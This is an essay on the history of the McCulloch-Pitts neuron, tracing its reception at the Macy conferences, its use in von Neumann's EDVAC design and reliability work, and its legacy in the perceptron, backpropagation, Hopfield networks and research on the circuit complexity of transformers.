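One way to recognize a shape wherever it appears is to bring every example into a standard position. When something appears at the edge of vision, a region of the midbrain called the superior colliculus works out its direction and distance from the centre of gaze, and sends signals that turn the eyes to reduce that distance until it reaches zero. This negative feedback brings the shape to the same place in the cortex wherever it first appeared.

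The other way is to generate all the versions of the input and average over them. Let φ be the pattern of activity and G a group of N transformations, which means a set, such as all the shifts along a scale, in which every transformation can be undone and any two in succession amount to another member of the set. Choose some test *f* that gives a number for any pattern. Then compute

A(φ) = (1/N) Σ f(Tφ), summed over every transformation T in G.

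If the input is a shifted version of φ, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so A does not change.

Musical chords give a small example. If the twelve semitones of an octave are numbered from 0 to 11 and arranged in a ring, C major is 0, 4 and 7. The test gives 1 if notes 0, 4 and 7 are all sounding and 0 otherwise. One shifts the chord through all twelve positions and adds up the results. The total is 1 for both C major and D major (2, 6 and 9), but 0 for C minor (0, 3 and 7). A cruder test, which requires only that notes 0 and 4 both be sounding, gives a total of 1 for major and minor alike. Identifying a pattern completely generally takes many different tests, though McCulloch thought that a few would do for practical purposes.

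McCulloch drew a circuit that could produce a chord at one pitch after another. It has a stack of sheets of relays, with slanting connections that shift the pattern a little further on each sheet. A relay fires only if an impulse from a slanting connection arrives together with a pulse sent across its sheet. As this pulse sweeps up the stack, the chord changes pitch. McCulloch suggested that the sweep might be the alpha rhythm, a rise and fall of voltage in the cortex about ten times a second, because people can distinguish about ten chords a second. He admitted that the match might be a coincidence. He designed a similar circuit for shapes of different sizes, and two colleagues mistook the drawing for a diagram of the visual cortex.

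The idea had some experimental support. When surgeons stimulated the primary visual cortex of waking patients, the patients reported blurred circles of light, but when they stimulated the neighbouring secondary area, the patients reported a form that seemed to have no particular size. This is roughly what one would expect if the secondary area received the averages. The corresponding experiment for hearing would be to stimulate the secondary auditory area and ask the patient whether the chord had a particular pitch, but nobody had asked this. McCulloch said that his specific hypotheses were "almost certainly wrong at some point".

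At the fourth conference, in October 1947, the leading Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler presented a rival to McCulloch and Pitts' discrete model, explaining perception by continuous fields in the cortex. The American Society for Cybernetics reports that Pitts and McCulloch attacked his theory as lacking an empirical basis, and that a long argument over the two models followed. The psychologist Molly Harrower was so disappointed by Köhler's reception that she threatened to resign. The others persuaded her to stay, but she had left by 1949.

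McCulloch raised specific objections in his other papers from the time. The primary visual cortex does not preserve the visual field as a single picture, because the field is split down the middle and the two halves go to widely separated places. The retina also discards much of the original pattern before signals reach the brain. He and Pitts nevertheless thought the Gestalt psychologists' observations invaluable, and agreed that a perceived form is more than the sum of its parts. They thought this was to be expected of neurons that respond to coincidences.

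These are good objections to a field that copies the visual scene. The complaint about missing evidence is weaker, since McCulloch and Pitts had little direct evidence for their own circuits either. Their circuits had the advantage of specifying connections that an anatomist could look for.

### Von Neumann's letter to Wiener

Between the second and third conferences, von Neumann raised a different kind of problem in a letter to Wiener dated 29 November 1946. He praised the "great positive contribution" of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch, but thought it had left the study of the brain worse off. Istrail and Marcus print the letter's central passage in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*.

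Von Neumann thought McCulloch and Pitts' result was too general. They had shown "in absolute and hopeless generality" that a suitable mechanism, and in particular a neural one, could do anything that can be defined constructively. Observing what an organism does therefore cannot reveal how it does it. An animal that responds only when a light and a sound coincide might have a single AND unit, or any of countless larger nets with the same behaviour. To find out which, one would have to examine the cells themselves. Von Neumann thought this was hopeless for the human brain, whose digital part alone had a million times more units than ENIAC, the electronic computer completed shortly before. He compared the methods of neurology to studying a computer with a fire hose. He proposed studying far simpler organisms instead, even ones as simple as viruses.

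Von Neumann, like many others, ignored the need for a tape. His argument still holds when this is corrected, because very many different nets can do each of the limited class of things that finite nets can do.

McCulloch in effect replied in his 1948 lecture. He agreed that the general theory was "merely glorified tautology", which no experiment could refute. But experiments could refute particular hypotheses within it, such as the circuits for chords and shapes, because these made predictions about anatomy and electrical activity. This seems right, and it gives the calculus a more modest role as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain. It does not remove von Neumann's practical difficulty. McCulloch conceded that nobody could hope to measure the inputs and outputs of the whole cortex, and that nobody had yet managed to analyze even the simplest reflex arc.

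### Are there enough neurons for memory?

In the discussion after the same lecture, von Neumann accepted that one could build a memory entirely out of loops of neurons, but suspected that this would take more neurons than the nervous system has. He asked why neurologists were so sure that the brain did not store memories this way. Most of them told him that memory depended on lasting changes in the nerve cell, perhaps in its threshold. He thought it would be better to admit that they had no idea where the memory organ was.

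McCulloch replied with the case of a man over eighty who spent eight hours at a board meeting working out the sale of a railroad. The man mastered a great deal of detail and summarised it brilliantly at the end. Minutes later he told his secretary that he felt he ought to have gone to a board meeting, and he never recalled any of it. McCulloch took this to be memory in loops, which lasts only as long as the activity continues. As he and Pitts had argued in 1943, childhood memories must have some other basis because they outlast sleep and seizures. This second half of the argument is stronger than the first, because the old man's case is consistent with storage in loops but nobody had observed the loops.

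Von Neumann did not attend the sixth conference, in March 1949, but he sent a message, which the participants discussed first. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, he had calculated the number of neurons and connections in the brain and concluded that they could not account for human abilities without some other contribution, such as the biochemistry inside the neuron. The physiologists liked the idea, but McCulloch defended the neuron model. Pitts ended the debate by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid. His answer did not stop the search for memory storage below the level of the cell. At the same meeting, the physicist Heinz von Foerster presented a quantum mechanical theory of memory.

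Estimates that McCulloch reported in 1953 suggest that von Neumann was right about loops, even if his calculation was flawed. John Stroud, who had been a guest in 1949, assumed that a person takes in ten "snapshots" a second, each containing, for example, a thousand bits. That is 10,000 bits a second, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ bits in sixty years of sixteen-hour days. Von Foerster based his estimate instead on how quickly memories fade and how fast people can recall them. The two roughly agreed on a capacity between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits.

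A net of *n* neurons, each on or off, has 2ⁿ states and so can hold at most *n* bits in its activity. For the whole brain that is about 10¹⁰ bits, at least a thousand times too few, and storing that many would leave no neurons free for anything else. McCulloch noted that people keep only a few per cent of the items permanently, but a few per cent of 10¹³ is still more than ten times what the loops could hold. The estimates are crude because they depend on the assumed size of a snapshot, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the loops to have enough capacity.

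In the same summary, McCulloch said that he and Pitts had regarded loops as "logically sufficient, but physiologically improbable" as an explanation of all memory. He now used them to explain only short-lived memory. He said that the main store consisted of altered synapses, with each bit spread over many junctions in a net, and that the brain probably found an item by its content rather than by an address. This fits poorly with the 1943 paper's fifth assumption, that the wiring does not change. McCulloch had already said in 1948 that this made no difference to the theory, since loops could in principle do whatever any other memory did. That is true if the supply of neurons is unlimited, which von Neumann had questioned.

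### Circular preferences

Neural nets also came up in the conferences' debate about purpose. The psychiatrists wanted a common measure for human desires, like the one they believed economists had in price and marginal utility. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie proposed ranking needs by urgency, beginning with moderate temperature and air and ending with sex. McCulloch answered with an example from his 1945 paper "A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nerve Nets".

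Six neurons are enough to produce a circular preference. They form three feedback loops, each serving a different end, A, B or C. Links between the loops let one suppress another when both are active. If A's loop suppresses B's, B's suppresses C's, and C's suppresses A's, the animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

No single scale of value can describe these choices. If each end had a value *v*, the first two preferences would require v(A) > v(B) > v(C), and the third would require v(C) > v(A), which is impossible. McCulloch concluded that one can predict the animal's choices only from its wiring. He also denied that such an animal is disordered, since it makes the same choices every time, even though the order of its preferences is circular.

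McCulloch said in 1953 that an organism wired by chance would have such a circle half the time. That is correct only if A already dominates B and B already dominates C, the condition he had given in 1948. If all three links are random, two of the eight possible arrangements are circular, so the probability is a quarter.

The example proves that a very small nervous system could have circular preferences, but only experiments can show whether real animals do. McCulloch's main evidence was the rats in the *Recapitulation*, which made circular choices between food, sex and avoiding pain. He added a second test, with rats so deprived that half choose food and half choose sex. A common scale implies that they should put up with the same punishment for either, but they would take far more for sex.

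These results describe groups of rats, which weakens them a little. A group can have circular preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking. For example, if three rats rank the ends A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. McCulloch said that almost all the rats preferred food to sex, but gave no proportions for the other two comparisons. If those were bare majorities, each rat could still have had a consistent ranking.

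## From von Neumann's computers to trainable networks

The year before the first Macy Conference, von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts' idealised neurons to describe a digital computer. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated June 1945, gave the logical design of a machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were planning as ENIAC's successor. EDVAC was to store its program in the same memory as its data.

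### Idealised neurons in the EDVAC report

Von Neumann wanted to work out the machine's logic before anyone settled the details of its electronics, so he described the machine in terms of elements that are either on or off and respond after a fixed delay. He noted that neurons behave this way if one ignores their more complicated properties, as McCulloch and Pitts had done, and that relays or vacuum tubes could imitate these simplified neurons. In his diagrams, each element is a circle with excitatory and inhibitory inputs and a small threshold.

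One circuit in the report adds two binary numbers, which arrive one digit at a time, lowest digit first. At each step there are three digits to add: one from each number, A and B, and the carry C from the step before. The next carry is 1 if at least two of the three are 1. A single neuron with a threshold of 2 can compute this if A, B and the neuron itself each have one excitatory synapse onto it:

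C(t) = 1 if A(t−1) + B(t−1) + C(t−1) ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of the digits are 1. One way to compute it is to send the same three signals to a neuron with a threshold of 1 and another with a threshold of 3. An AND NOT unit then fires if the threshold-1 neuron fired and the carry neuron did not, which means that exactly one digit was 1. An OR unit combines this with the delayed signal of the threshold-3 neuron. The table adds 3 to 3, or 011 to 011 in binary, and omits the three-step delay before each sum digit appears.

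| Step | A | B | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the last step to the first, the sum is 110, or 6.

According to Piccinini, the main thing von Neumann took from the 1943 paper was this method of building a circuit for any logical function from a few standard units, which computer designers now call logic gates. Von Neumann did not use psychons or the theory of knowledge in the report.

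The method had other sources. Claude Shannon had shown in his 1937 master's thesis that Boolean algebra describes circuits of relays and switches, and one of his examples was a binary adder. The electronics did not come from McCulloch and Pitts. According to a biographical account from Carleton College, the design of ENIAC was complete, and work on EDVAC was just beginning, when von Neumann first visited the Pennsylvania engineers in 1944. McCulloch and Pitts did supply a notation in which every signal has a time and every element has the same delay, which suits a machine that works in regular steps. The notation spread through von Neumann's report. Turing cited the report in his 1945 computer design, and Piccinini notes that Turing was using its notation for logical networks by 1946.

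Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, write that digital computers and neural networks "share a common origin" in the 1943 paper. This claim is too strong for computers. Shannon's algebra and ENIAC would both have existed without the paper, though von Neumann would have described EDVAC differently.

### What a net can do and what words can describe

Von Neumann gave his fullest assessment of the theory in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, in a lecture published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He read McCulloch and Pitts as proving that a finite neural net can do anything one can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He thought the theorem ended the common argument that some abilities of the nervous system are beyond any mechanism, because an exact description of such an ability also specifies a net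 that has it.

His statement of the result is too broad because it ignores the need for a tape, a need he acknowledged in lectures four years later. It does hold for tasks that need only a bounded memory, including anything an animal could do in a lifetime.

Von Neumann was more interested in whether a description of manageable length exists. How a net might recognise triangles with straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only shading and no outline. Each addition makes the description longer, and recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. He suggested that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain. In that case nobody could derive the net from a logical formula, since the formula would be longer than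 the net itself.

Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the words "anything that could be put into verbal form". Von Neumann answered that describing what the nervous system outwardly does might take ten or twenty years, and that one could then draw a net with the same behaviour. He suspected it would be much larger than a brain, possibly too large for the physical universe. The real problem was to find a net that fits inside a skull, runs on the body's energy supply and can grow under the control of genes. This is a more precise form of the complaint about generality in his 1946 letter to Wiener.

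McCulloch said in the same discussion that he and Pitts had thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine", and he credited Turing's paper with setting him on the right track. He also repeated his mistaken claim that the theory shows a nervous system can compute any computable number. But he agreed with von Neumann that the theory did not explain how a real brain carries out a particular operation, which required knowing the wiring. He envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, whereas a psychiatrist had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

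### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

McCulloch and Pitts had left malfunctions out of their theory, but von Neumann had to consider them because a computer might perform a trillion operations on one problem, and a single error could spoil the answer. He pointed out at the Hixon Symposium that nerves seem to avoid this danger by using an inefficient code. For example, a nerve that signals pressure fires more often when the pressure is higher. Sending a number near a million by counting takes about a million impulses, compared with twenty binary digits. But losing one impulse hardly changes the count, while losing one binary digit can halve the number.

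He also described a way to correct errors in machines. A computer that makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations will make about a hundred errors on a problem that takes 10¹² operations. If three such computers compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's answer, the chance of failure over the whole problem falls to about one in 33 million, assuming the comparison never fails.

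Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption and supposed that every unit, including those that take the votes, fails with the same probability ε. His basic component was a majority unit, which fires if at least two of its three inputs fire. It is a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with a threshold of 2, like the carry neuron in the adder. It works as an AND unit if one input is always silent and as an OR unit if one input is always active.

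Suppose that three copies of a circuit each give a wrong signal with probability η, independently of each other. A majority unit that takes their vote is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is 0.41% and η is 2%, for example, this happens about 0.12% of the time, and the voter's own failures bring the total to about 0.53%. The next working unit may depend on three different signals, each the result of such a vote. In the worst case, an error in any of them spoils the unit's output, so its error rate is at most 3 × 0.53% + 0.41%, or 2%. This equals the starting value of η, so errors do not build up however many layers follow.

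This method works only if ε is below about 0.73%, and it is impractical because each additional layer triples the number of units. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ units.

Von Neumann instead proposed replacing each line with a bundle of thousands. A bundle counts as on if at least 93% of its lines are active and as off if at most 7% are. Further units repeatedly push the proportion of active lines back towards one extreme or the other. He estimated that if units failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. A human nervous system would need about 28,000 to make only one serious error in 10,000 years.

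That was impractical for the technology of 1952, but von Neumann did not think it unreasonable for a brain. He had other reasons to doubt that brains work this way. The scheme followed the habits of mathematical logic too closely, nerves appeared to carry quantities in the density of their impulses, and the brain seemed to reach its results in far fewer successive steps than a computer. About ten years later, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

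The calculation also treats failures as independent. Von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. McCulloch, who repeats the question in *The Stability of Biological Systems*, treated it as a separate problem from unreliable parts. Alcohol, like a hormone, affects many neurons at once, so voting does not help.

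### Neurophysiologists and the frog's eye

Most neurophysiologists ignored the 1943 theory. Lettvin later said he was surprised that it did not stir neurobiologists' imagination, since their field had no theory at the time. He said it inspired the people who went into artificial intelligence instead. Piccinini suggests that the theory was too far from physiologists' laboratory work, since it neither made testable predictions nor explained their observations. McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their own later experiments.

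Physiologists also gained a better theory of the nerve impulse in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the changing voltage across a nerve membrane. Experimenters could compare the equations' predictions with measurements. Many mathematically minded neuroscientists returned to differential equations, which Rashevsky had used, but they still described what neurons do as computation, as McCulloch and Pitts had.

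The biologist Paul Weiss had raised another objection at the Hixon Symposium. An animal's nervous system often keeps working after an experimenter alters its pathways in ways nothing could have prepared it for. Von Neumann replied that a design can guard against a whole class of disturbances without anticipating each one. An electrical machine that tolerates a 10% change in any resistor will survive every experiment that stays within that limit. This answer works well for changes in the properties of components, but less well for Weiss's case, in which the connections themselves had changed.

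McCulloch and Pitts' best-known experimental work is *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959), a study of vision that they wrote with Lettvin and the biologist Humberto Maturana. The four recorded impulses from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve, looking for the stimulus that excited each fibre most and then for the feature of that stimulus that mattered. Each fibre receives signals from many receptors over a fairly large area of the retina. The fibres responded mainly to the pattern of local differences in light, not to the light's intensity.

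Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre. The first responded to edges that stayed in view, the second to small dark objects with a curved outline, the third to moving edges, and the fourth to dimming. The second type fired strongly when something the size of a fly moved against a background, but not when the whole background moved. The eye therefore sends the brain signals about a few features that matter to a frog, rather than a copy of the image.

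In a popular version of the story, told by the journalist Amanda Gefter in a 2015 article, this result refuted the logical theory of the brain and broke Pitts. Lettvin recalls in the article that the frog's eye convinced Pitts that logic did not have the central role he had expected. This may well be a fair account of Pitts's disappointment, but he had already been withdrawing from his work since 1952, when Wiener broke off relations with him and McCulloch.

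It is much weaker as an account of the evidence. The 1943 theorems concern what idealised nets can do, and a net of such neurons could also detect small moving objects. A fibre that fires when a small dark object moves nearby is a rather good example of McCulloch's idea that an impulse implies something about its cause. McCulloch also kept the logical approach, arguing in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that a real neuron could compute any logical function of its inputs, including those a simple threshold unit cannot compute.

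The study did count against the view that the eye passes on points of light and the brain does all the processing, as in the circuits of "How We Know Universals". Later recordings from the retina were more damaging to the 1943 model of the neuron, because they showed that many retinal cells respond with smoothly varying voltages and send no impulses, so the all-or-none law does not apply to them.

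### How learning changed the 1943 neuron

Researchers who wanted to build networks were freer to change the neuron than physiologists were. The first important change came from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens. In a common modern form of the rule, the strength of a connection grows by a small multiple of the product of the two neurons' activities, so it changes only when both are active.

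McCulloch and Pitts had considered almost the same process, but only to show that a fixed net with a loop could replace it. Von Neumann's 1952 lectures show how awkward this replacement is. He designed a fixed net that learns to expect signal *b* after signal *a* once it has counted 256 cases. An improved version forgets the association after 64 counterexamples in a row. He described the original net as learning "in the crudest and most inefficient way". Each possible association needs its own counter, whereas Hebb's rule can apply to every connection in a network without anyone deciding which ones will matter.

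The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used adjustable connections in the perceptron, which he published in 1958. He objected to designing nets by symbolic logic because this requires exact wiring and close synchronisation, whereas biologists know only the general organisation of a brain. He instead used probability theory and started with partly random connections. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes a three-layer network in which only the weights between the middle and output layers could change.

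A weight is a number, positive or negative, that multiplies the signal on a connection. An inhibitory input therefore subtracts from the total and no longer blocks the neuron outright. The later error-correcting version of the rule increases the weights of an output unit's active inputs if the unit should have fired but did not, and reduces them if it fired wrongly. The unit is still close to the one in the 1943 paper, since it adds up its inputs and is either on or off.

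A single unit of this kind cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is θ. It must stay silent when neither input is active, so θ > 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so it also fires when both inputs are active. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in a 1969 book, which the Nobel Committee blames for a pause in funding. McCulloch and Pitts could already build a net for this function by adding neurons between the inputs and the output, but nobody had a good general way to train those middle neurons.

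An on-off unit is difficult to train because its output does not show when it is nearly right. If its threshold is 2 and its inputs add up to 1.4, raising a weight so that they add up to 1.5 does not change the output. A graded unit might instead have the output 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* is the total input minus the threshold. The same adjustment then raises the output from about 0.35 to 0.38, and one can calculate whether this change brings the network's final answer closer to the right one.

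Backpropagation makes this calculation for every weight. The network first computes its answer. The algorithm then measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that this method could train middle layers to do tasks that networks without them cannot do. The Nobel Committee notes that others had used the same calculation earlier for related problems.

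Nets with circles developed separately. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had on-off units that compared a weighted sum with a threshold, but they updated at random times rather than in step. Hopfield set the weights by Hebb's rule so that the network would settle into one of several stored patterns. Given a misspelled word, for example, it could settle into the nearest correct one. The network stored memories in its connections and retrieved them by content, as McCulloch had suggested in 1953 that the brain does. Hopfield later showed that graded units could do the same, so his network did not depend on the all-or-none law.

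### Artificial neurons today

The usual artificial neuron still adds up its inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Its signals are continuous numbers, and training sets its weights, which developers usually keep fixed once the network is in use. Nobody assigns the unit a proposition, so researchers have to investigate what its activity represents, and after training one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

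The Nobel Committee calls the 1943 work a "launch pad" for research into both biological and artificial networks. It also describes the original neuron as forming a weighted sum of binary signals, which makes it look more modern than it was. Whole-number weights, with a large enough negative weight for inhibition, can reproduce the 1943 firing rule, but the paper had no adjustable weights. The claim about biological research needs more qualification because few physiologists took up the theory.

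Researchers also use networks of threshold units to study transformers, the networks behind current language models. A threshold circuit is a network without loops in which each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, and a number of units that grows only moderately with input length, can do whatever a transformer of limited numerical precision can do in one pass. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they proved that an idealised transformer given blank filler symbols can do exactly what these circuits can.

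If complexity theorists are right about the limits of such circuits, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise all of Kleene's regular events in one pass when the input is long, although a small McCulloch-Pitts net with circles can, because it takes another step for each new input. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can recognise them all if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A model can also overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, using its text much as a Turing machine uses its tape.

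In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how far the artificial unit is from a real neuron by training networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict the cell's impulses to the millisecond. When they removed from the simulation one type of receptor, which makes the cell's branches respond nonlinearly, a network with a single middle layer was enough.

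The number of layers depends partly on the kind of network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell using a model with slowly fading internal memories and fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters. The model is far smaller than the earlier network, but still much more complex than a threshold and a count of synapses.
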